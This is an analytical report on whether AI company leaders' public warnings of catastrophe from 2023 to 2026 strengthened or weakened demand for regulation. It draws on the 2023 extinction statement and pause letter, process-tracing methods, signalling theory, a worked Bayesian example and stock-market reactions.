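# Do AI Company Leaders' Warnings of Catastrophe Spur Regulation or Reassure Regulators?

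## The warnings and who gave them

A catastrophic-risk warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Since 2023, the chief executives of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have been among those giving such warnings. Observers disagree about how the executives' warnings affected demand for outside restriction, meaning binding limits that someone other than the company sets and enforces. A warning from an AI system's maker might make that demand more believable. It might also reassure people that experts have the danger under control, or make them suspect that the companies want rules that serve their own interests.

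### The companies and their leaders

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, according to *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete that compiled technology executives' statements on the subject. All three companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind.

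The usual account of the danger starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at every kind of mental work. Such a system could help build a more capable successor, which could do the same in turn, until one of them could overpower humanity. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they call an AI far beyond human ability superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) explains that people could also do the damage themselves, by using AI to design biological weapons, launch cyberattacks or cripple infrastructure.

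Several prominent figures have estimated the probability of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has gone as high as 20 percent, and Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". These estimates do not all describe the same event, since things could go really badly without human extinction. Axios also cautions that inside an AI lab, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Nobody has a way to measure the danger, so the figures are best taken as a sign of how seriously each speaker regards it.

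Some frontier developers, here called "safety-branded developers", present care about AI danger as part of their identity. Anthropic is the clearest example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for slower development, Amodei (2026) described the company's founding idea as a middle way between leaving the technology to others and building it recklessly. Anthropic would show that a careful company could also succeed commercially, and so get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

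Hiring is one way the "race to the top" is supposed to work. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this account and likes the mechanism, but worries that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, giving rivals a false impression of how much it attracts recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to run its race to the top, which induces others to do the same, and that Anthropic's own "top" is woefully inadequate. The label therefore describes how a company presents itself and doesn't establish that the company is safer.

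OpenAI's leaders have used similar language. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say their "core belief" is that AI should leave people in control.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on society-wide risks from AI, published it on 30 May 2023 with the names of executives and scientists who had signed it. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

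According to the short preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to open up discussion. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. An opinion is common knowledge when each person who holds it also knows that the others hold it. A researcher who had worried privately could now see that Hinton and the head of OpenAI worried too, and could speak with less fear of looking eccentric.

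The organisers checked signatures by email confirmation or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people signed on the first day. Altman, Hassabis and both Amodeis signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Other signatories from industry included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Academic signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and AI professors from China. At least one sitting legislator, US Congressman Ted Lieu, also signed. The environmentalist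 Bill McKibben told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

The leaders of Meta, Facebook's owner and a large AI developer, did not sign, as the press release pointed out. The Decoder named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among those missing. LeCun told the *MIT Technology Review* that fear of an AI takeover was "preposterously ridiculous", as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), an extract from an ABC News report.

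The sentence contains no ask, this report's term for a specific policy that a speaker requests along with a warning. Signatories agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, without endorsing any way to do it. The text mentions no regulator, law, licence or limit on what a company may build, and does not specify who should do the work. A supporter of strict licensing could sign it, and so could an executive who thought companies should manage the risk on their own.

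### The pause letter of March 2023

By contrast, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from two months earlier, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023, and it reached the press a week later. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

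During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside experts to audit and oversee them. The signatories also listed what they wanted from policymakers:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking, so that people could tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
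- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

The letter's signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and they replied, "That point is now."

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Mostaque, and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture. The count on the institute's website later reached 31,810. The institute verified signatures poorly at first. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted in an FAQ that someone had shared the letter on social media before its release, and that pranksters or opponents had added people who had never agreed to sign.

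Altman and Hassabis did not sign the March letter, but they did sign the May sentence. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer thought the lack of detail in the May statement was a large part of what attracted Altman and Amodei, because the sentence made their technology look powerful without committing them to anything that might limit their options.

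That may be right, but a more innocent explanation is also possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that a longer statement can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped that the sentence would prompt others to think about policies. By his account, the organisers kept it short to gather a broad coalition. Mostaque and Bengio signed both texts; Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records Bengio's signature on the March letter. Signing the sentence, which requested no specific measures, therefore doesn't prove that someone opposed stronger ones. The two documents establish only that, in the spring of 2023, Altman and Hassabis were willing to state the danger in the gravest terms and did not join the most prominent demand that their companies stop.

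### Leaders who play the danger down

Many others in the technology industry shared LeCun's view. Obsolete found that, of the people then running the largest technology firms, only Musk had explicitly said that AI might end humanity. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," he said, and compared it to a microwave oven. He was more cautious in front of an audience, where he insisted that no AI should learn without a human in the loop. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018 and said in 2023 that AI was more likely to save people than to destroy them. His successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in 2024 about AI's astounding benefits and did not mention extinction.

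Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was more careful, saying that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to posing that kind of risk. According to *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz that Obsolete cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to get the impression that companies like Facebook might do the world harm. If this second-hand account is accurate, at least one executive thought warnings would make regulation more likely nine years before the extinction statement.

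Microsoft's leaders took both positions. Scott and Horvitz signed for the company, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".

The leaders who warned of catastrophe did not always do so with the same force. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In an interview just before he briefly lost his job at OpenAI in November 2023, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" named disruption to jobs as the only specific downside. Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits in October 2024, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Obsolete attributes the softer tone mainly to pressure from investors,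 lawyers and regulators as the companies grew, but says the two men may simply have changed their minds.

The tone hardened again in 2026, when the executives began using the fear of losing control against one another. On 16 November Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for living like pampered Labradors, with machines in charge, was a terrible sales pitch. A few days later Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Amodei took the remarks as aimed at him. According to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir céder le libre arbitre humain* (2026), he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to machines, and accused unnamed AI bosses of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Meta's head of AI was now warning about control,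 although the company's leaders had refused to sign the extinction statement in 2023.

### The main warnings, 2023 to 2026

- 22 March 2023: Musk, Bengio and others call for a six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute letter.
- 30 May 2023: Altman, Hassabis and Amodei sign the Center for AI Safety statement on extinction.
- July 2023: Amodei testifies before the Senate Judiciary Committee, two months after Altman.
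- 2025: Amodei gives Axios his 25 percent estimate.
- January 2026: Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to wield it.
- June 2026: Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links full recursive self-improvement to a greater risk of losing control.
- June 2026: Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI's coming effect on policy with that of nuclear weapons.
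- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives"; Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, backs him and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, as Axios reports.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for companies to slow the improvement of AI models.
- 14 September 2026: Altman warns that humans could lose control to AI, or that one person or company could gather too much power, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* recounts.
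- 30 November 2026: Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei writes that AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

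## Two readings of the warnings and what would show each

The timing of the warnings does not show how they affected policy. A law passed after a warning may have had nothing to do with it, and a legislature that did nothing might have acted if a warning had not reassured it. Measuring the effect would require knowing how much demand for outside restriction there would have been without the warnings, which nobody can observe directly.

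### Four possible effects

On the spur reading, leaders' warnings strengthened demands for outside restriction. A legislator who would have dismissed a fear voiced by an activist takes it seriously from the head of OpenAI, partly because people tend to believe speakers who seem to be harming their own interests. The legislator then wants binding limits sooner, or stricter ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, makes the related argument that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now because it widens the range of risks that rules might address. That argument concerns what should follow from the warnings, and officials may not have drawn the same conclusion.

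On the reassurance reading, leaders' warnings weakened demands for regulation by suggesting that experts had the danger in hand. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists this among the ways companies can gain from talking about extinction, and quotes a summary of their message to regulators that ends "only we can help you". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the day the extinction statement came out, cautioned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". The reassurance reading requires both that officials trusted the companies and that this trust made them less willing to impose limits, so an official who admires Altman but votes for strict rules is not evidence for it.

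A warning has a discrediting effect when hearers distrust the regulation it supports because of who issued the warning. They may decide that the danger is marketing, or that the proposed rules would shut out smaller competitors. The second suspicion is a fear of regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control. Lazar and colleagues shared it, writing that the industry leaders who signed had proposed interventions that would "further cement their power". Reassurance and discrediting both lead to less restriction, so counting laws cannot distinguish them. But they rest on opposite beliefs about the companies, which the reasons officials give sometimes reveal.

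The warnings may also have had no effect. In that case, officials would have wanted the same rules at the same time without the warnings, even if they found them convenient to quote.

Any of these claims also needs to be specific about which regulation it covers. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural*, companies can appear to call for regulation of extremely powerful systems while avoiding rules for "lesser" technologies, and can draw attention away from legal questions such as copyright and surveillance. If so, the same speech could increase demand for limits on frontier models while reducing demand for rules on products people already use.

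### One warning, several audiences

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can change how honest a speaker is with the first. Chief executives who speak in public have several audiences. Investors may hear a warning about dangerously powerful AI as good news about how powerful the company's product will be, and a legislator who knows that investors are listening has a reason to discount the warning.

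Legislators also differ in whom they listen to. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, asking respondents to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats were more inclined to seek guidance from academics, the federal government and international bodies. Other things being equal, an executive's warning should therefore carry more weight with Republicans.

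However, Democratic and Republican legislators preferred different remedies. Among Democrats, 67 percent preferred formal government regulation. Among Republicans, 38 percent did, while 53 percent preferred less formal oversight and 8 percent wanted the industry to regulate itself. A Republican who believed an executive's warning might therefore ask for a voluntary code. The survey is only a rough guide, since about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part, none of them from California, and they answered before ChatGPT was released.

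Executive branch officials can ask companies for promises or appoint advisers without waiting for a legislature to vote, and they often need the companies' cooperation to learn what the systems can do. Reassurance can therefore influence them in more ways than it can influence legislators.

Voters don't negotiate rules and mostly encounter warnings as headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. The statement doesn't propose a particular policy, so agreeing with it doesn't commit a voter to any restriction. We also can't tell from the percentages who persuaded the respondents, or whether they had held the view all along.

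### What each reading predicts

If the warnings spurred regulation, some officials should cite them as their reason for acting, and bills should come after the warnings and go beyond what the companies want. Lobbying is a simpler explanation for a bill that contains exactly what a company requested. It is a much weaker explanation when a legislator quotes a chief executive to defend a rule that the executive's company opposes.

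If the warnings spur regulation, people who had been undecided should also move toward supporting it. Committed supporters would cite Altman or Amodei whether or not either man had changed anyone's mind, so a citation from a legislator who had doubted the danger, or had seen no need for a law, is better evidence.

If the warnings reassured officials, those officials would likely defer to executives in hearings. They might ask the companies to design the rules, or accept a description of a company's own precautions as an answer to a question about law. Governments would likely accept voluntary commitments (public promises that no law enforces) instead of passing legislation, and give company staff advisory roles.

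All of these signs can have other causes. A government may accept promises because its legislature is deadlocked, and keep working on a law in the meantime. Accepting promises is evidence of reassurance only if officials then dropped, delayed or weakened a binding rule they would otherwise have pursued.

Advisory roles are ambiguous for a different reason. Officials who know little about a technology may consult the people who build it, whether or not they trust them. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that 52 percent of the elected local officials they surveyed did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent did (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*).

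A discrediting effect should show up in the arguments of a bill's opponents, who would cite the company's support as a reason to vote no. Some people who had liked the bill would turn against it on learning that the company supported it. If the warnings made no difference, officials' positions should follow their party and local interests, and legislatures where nobody mentioned the executives should act about as early and as strictly as those where members often did.

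One speech could also spur a state senator to act, reassure a White House adviser and make a voter suspicious. A national total might then show no change even though the speech had altered several people's behaviour.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Researchers who study lobbying have a similar problem. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguished three ways to measure a group's influence: tracing the process that led to a decision, assessing the influence people attribute to the group, and checking how far the outcome matched the group's wishes. He found shortcomings in all three. The last can mislead because a company may get the law it wanted for reasons that have nothing to do with the company.

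An experiment would give cleaner evidence, but nobody can rerun 2023 without the executives' warnings. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested a related question by sending US state legislators different messages about AI policy. Compared with a control group, expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 percent and narratives raised it by 34 percent. Messages can evidently get legislators to pay attention to AI, but their engagement does not show how they would vote, and the experiment did not test warnings from the heads of AI companies.

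That leaves process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence" in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The researcher reconstructs the order of events in a single case and looks for facts that fit one explanation better than its rivals. Two standard process-tracing tests, which Van Evera (2016) describes in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, are especially useful here.

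If a claim fails a hoop test, researchers can discard it, but passing only keeps the claim possible and weakens its rivals somewhat. The simplest such test is timing, since a warning cannot have caused a bill that was drafted before it. If a senator's staff finished a draft in April 2023, the extinction statement of 30 May cannot have prompted it. The statement could still have won the bill votes later or led to stricter amendments, so researchers have to test each step separately. A draft from June would pass the timing test, but this would be weak evidence that the statement caused it, because every other bill drafted that summer would pass too.

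A smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports a claim that passes it but only slightly weakens one that fails. Suppose that the day after hearing an executive testify, a legislator writes to a colleague that she had not planned to introduce a bill but now will. Her letter would be strong evidence that the warning changed her mind, because it is hard to explain otherwise. If no such letter turns up, the warning may still have changed her mind, since most people leave no record of such changes.

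The date of the evidence matters because politicians have reasons to quote the industry even when its warnings didn't persuade them. A sponsor who has already decided to act might quote an executive because the company would then find it awkward to call the bill alarmist. A private note from the week of the warning is therefore better evidence of persuasion than a speech at the signing ceremony.

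Collier stresses that the strength of a test depends on the researcher's assumptions. His running example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a timid man is suspected of a savage murder. The man's timidity clears him if timid people never commit such murders, but only casts some doubt on his guilt if they seldom do. Researchers could similarly disagree about how much it matters that a sponsor publicly quoted Altman, depending on how often they think politicians quote people who have not influenced them. Much of the evidence about the warnings is of this weaker sort, which Collier calls a "straw in the wind". Several such pieces can together support a claim that none would support alone.

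### Other causes of the same events

A confounder here is something other than the warnings that could have produced the same change at about the same time. The largest is ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of US counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

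This shift fits the spur reading, but the warnings may not have caused it. The second survey came around the time of the extinction statement, but also half a year after millions of people had begun using ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation, and say that they cannot rule out other influences. They also drew a new sample for the second survey, so they cannot tell whether individual officials changed their minds.

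The influence of independent scientists is harder to separate from that of the executives, because Hinton, Bengio and others signed the same extinction statement. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, legislators of both parties ranked academics second, on average, among the groups to hear from on AI's ethical and social implications. A legislator who cites "the experts" who signed may be thinking of the scientists, and would perhaps have been just as worried without the executives' signatures. Evidence for the spur reading is stronger when an official names an executive or a company, and stronger still when the official gives the speaker's position as the reason for believing the warning.

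Real incidents can also change minds. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 debate in Idaho over software that assesses defendants before trial. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, and some who had opposed regulation became interested, although no chief executive had warned them of anything. When an incident and a warning occur in the same month, an official's own explanation may be the only way to tell which one changed their mind.

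A legislature may pass a strict law after a warning simply because an election has given the more regulation-minded party a majority. Comparing members of the same party before and after the warning helps separate its effect from the election's. Other industries may also shape a law to protect their own interests. In Idaho, the head of a trade association for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, was central to drafting and amending the bill. Looking at who drafted a bill helps identify this kind of influence.

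### Passing a law and restricting a company

A law's passage is a poor measure of its strength. Hatz and colleagues report that US state legislators introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023, a 440 percent increase on the year before, and that 14 became law. Many of these laws dealt with particular uses of AI, such as fake videos in political advertising, and some only set up groups to study AI. The totals show that AI had become a popular topic in legislatures, but they do not measure demand for limits on frontier developers.

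Weakening a bill can get it passed. Idaho's bill first required proof that the assessment software was free of bias. After its sponsor dropped that requirement and kept only public access to information about the software, the legislature passed it unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though the amendment had no means of enforcement. Jacobson and colleagues say agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus," in which one party accepts the rules as a first step and the other accepts them to prevent stronger ones.

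A mild law that follows a warning is compatible with both main readings. It might be the first result of a new demand for restriction, or a gesture by officials who thought the companies could manage the rest. Telling these apart requires looking at what the law forbids, who enforces it, what the penalties are, and how much of the original bill survived. A strict bill that narrowly fails can be better evidence of demand for outside restriction than a disclosure rule that passes unanimously.

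## When a warning about one's own product is credible

The spur reading relies on a common intuition about speakers who seem to harm themselves. American courts rely on it too. They normally refuse to hear what an absent person said outside court, but the Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for a statement against interest: one so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Applied to the heads of AI companies, the argument runs like this:

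- People rarely say things that harm their own interests unless they believe them.
- A chief executive who says that the company's product could kill everyone harms the company's interests.
- The executive therefore probably believes it, and is probably well informed, because few people are closer to the product.

Even if all of this holds, a hearer may decide that Amodei is sincere and still think he is mistaken about the danger, or accept the danger and reject what he wants done about it. James Czerniawski, who works on technology policy at the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, takes the second position in The Blaze (2026). He grants that AI poses real risks, but he opposes any coordinated slowdown and thinks companies should fix specific engineering failures instead.

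In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted carrying it but said that it belonged to someone else. The US Supreme Court ruled that the hearsay exception for statements against one's own interest covered only the parts of his statement that incriminated him, because mixing truth with falsehood is an effective way to lie. By the same reasoning, an executive's admission that a product is dangerous does not make the policy proposed alongside it more trustworthy.

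### Experiments with unexpected speakers

Psychologists have tested whether people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had participants read either a criminal's or a prosecutor's views on how much power the courts should have. Some read an argument for tougher courts and others one for more lenient courts. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for leniency, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for tougher courts.

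In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) distinguished "knowledge bias", where a speaker's background distorts his view, from "reporting bias", where he shades what he says to suit his audience. Participants read a politician's speech against a company that was polluting a river. Some had been told that he had ties to business or to environmentalists, and others that he was speaking to one of those groups. The same speech was more persuasive when it went against what participants expected. The politician seemed less biased when he had business ties, and more sincere when he was speaking to a business audience.

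Both experiments support the idea that people believe speakers more when they say something unexpected, but they don't show that people are right to do so. Participants also got clear clues about each speaker's interests or sympathies, whereas a senator listening to Amodei has to guess. A senator who thinks AI companies want to seem powerful will expect them to warn of extinction, and so may discount a warning that others believe because it surprises them.

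### Cheap talk, costly signals and biased advisers

Most executives' warnings are speeches or essays, which cost almost nothing to produce. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such cheap talk can convey. In their model, an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. Given the same facts, the two would prefer somewhat different decisions. The message can still convey information, but only imprecisely, and it becomes less precise as their preferences diverge. If their preferences differ enough, the receiver should ignore the message.

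Suppose an executive would like legislators to be slightly more worried than the evidence justifies. If he tells them the risk is 25 percent, they should suspect he thinks it is 20. Once they correct for this, he has a reason to say 30. Legislators therefore can't keep believing an exact figure, though they might believe a vaguer claim that the risk is serious.

A costly signal can be more informative. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes employers who cannot tell which applicants are productive. If productive people find education easier, a degree can identify them even if they learned nothing useful, because getting one would be too costly for the others. The signal depends on this difference in cost, so an expense that fell equally on everyone would not separate the two groups in his model.

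Some people who have left AI companies come closer to meeting this condition than their former bosses. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Someone who expects catastrophe values such equity less than someone who expects the shares to keep rising. Alexander thinks that Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Czerniawski replies that people can now gain fame and political influence by raising the alarm about AI, which would offset some of the loss.

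Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, provides the best theoretical support for the view that these warnings spur regulation. An adviser with a known bias will usually recommend the option he favours unless the evidence against it is strong, so his advice is most informative when it goes against his bias. A legislator who assumes that AI companies dislike regulation should therefore learn little when one of them calls a bill unnecessary, and much more when one asks for limits. But the legislator has to be right about the company's bias, and a company that expected to gain from regulation would favour it.

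### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a warning's credibility depends on the speaker's incentives. In this example, which uses invented numbers, AI poses a serious danger in 20 of 100 possible worlds, so a hearer starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance of serious danger. An AI company's leader then issues a warning.

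Suppose first that the leader warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. He would then warn in 16 of the 20 dangerous worlds and in 16 of the 80 safe ones. Half of the worlds with a warning are dangerous, so the hearer's belief should rise to 50 percent:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

| What the leader gains or loses by warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after a warning |
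|---|---|---|---|
| Little either way | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Prestige or sales | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| A heavy cost | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% |

If warnings bring prestige or sales, the leader also warns in 48 of the 80 safe worlds, so a warning should barely change anyone's mind. If warnings hurt his interests, he almost never warns without reason, but he often keeps quiet even when the danger is real. His silence is then weaker evidence of safety, and should lower the hearer's belief in the danger to only about 12 percent, compared with about 6 percent when warnings bring prestige or sales.

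Several leaders giving the same warning could be very persuasive if they had reached their views independently. Using the first row's numbers, three such warnings would raise the hearer's belief to 94 percent. But the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have read many of the same arguments, hired from one another's companies, and watched how the public reacted to each other's statements. Their three signatures on the extinction statement are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be.

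People who trust the executives' warnings think the executives would rarely have given them if there were no danger, while people who call the warnings marketing think the executives would have given them anyway.

### The claim that danger sells

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings can both alarm people and work as advertising. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, reasons that companies seeking enormous valuations have to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end the species. He calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", so proving that Amodei is sincere would not refute his argument. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies the same idea to investment, arguing that a machine that could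 destroy everyone also seems worth a huge share of society's resources.

The timing has added to the suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic both talked about slowing AI development in June 2026, the same month they announced preliminary filings to go public. The AI critic Gary Marcus said this sounded to him like "pre-IPO marketing", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

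AI executives also accuse one another of using fear as marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that it would let only a few vetted companies use it. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool, also with restricted access.

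According to *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an opinion column in The Straits Times, studies going back to the 1940s have found that admitting the weaknesses of a case can make it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. This raises a deeper problem for the argument from self-interest, because speakers who know about the effect have a reason to say things that only appear to harm them.

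The objection is more convincing for some warnings than for others. Customers will pay for a model that finds hidden flaws in operating systems, so a warning about that ability also advertises the product. A warning that a model could escape human control is less effective as advertising. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails, but businesses also want software that does what it is told, and a warning about loss of control gives them reason to doubt that it will.

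Obsolete argues that if talk of extinction helped technology companies, more of their leaders would engage in it, and Altman and Amodei would not have softened their tone just as their companies needed far more money. But both men returned to darker warnings in 2026, as their companies prepared to sell shares, which weakens the point about their tone. The comparison with other leaders assumes that all technology companies have similar interests. Nvidia sells chips and would suffer if AI development slowed, while Anthropic tells business customers that it is the careful choice. Jensen Huang's lack of concern is therefore weak evidence about whether warnings benefit Amodei.

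The warnings may also put off ordinary customers. Fast Company cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57 percent of respondents said AI's risks outweighed its potential benefits, and suggests that the executives' messages are partly to blame. The poll can't show whether they are, because people also associate AI with job losses, cheating and heavy energy use. A company that earns most of its money from businesses may also care more about what those businesses think.

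### The market reaction of 14 September 2026

Share prices offer a more direct way to look for costs. Amodei published his call for slower development on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk said they agreed. The following Monday, the PHLX index of chipmakers fell 5.9 percent and Nvidia fell 3.4 percent, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). The broader Nasdaq index lost only 0.56 percent. Outside the United States, The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) reported that SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2 percent during the day.

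Other technology shares rose. By mid-morning Alphabet had gained almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and keep profiting from the ones they had. Nvidia would not have that option because it depends on their spending. Three cybersecurity companies gained between 12 and 14 percent, according to the German market report *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (finanzen.at, 2026).

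This pattern looks like a bet that spending on AI hardware would fall and spending on security would rise. Investors seem to have responded more to the proposal in Amodei's essay than to the possibility of human extinction, but the essay contained both, so their effects on prices can't be separated cleanly. Other news may also have affected prices that day. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5 percent for the first time since 2023, oil was above $105 a barrel, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week.

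Even if the essay caused the whole drop in chip shares, other companies bore most of the loss. Anthropic and OpenAI were still private, so they had no share price that could fall. Musk's SpaceX, which was already listed, fell 2.5 percent in early trading. A warning works as a costly signal only if the speaker bears the cost, and a loss for Nvidia's shareholders is at best an indirect cost to Amodei.

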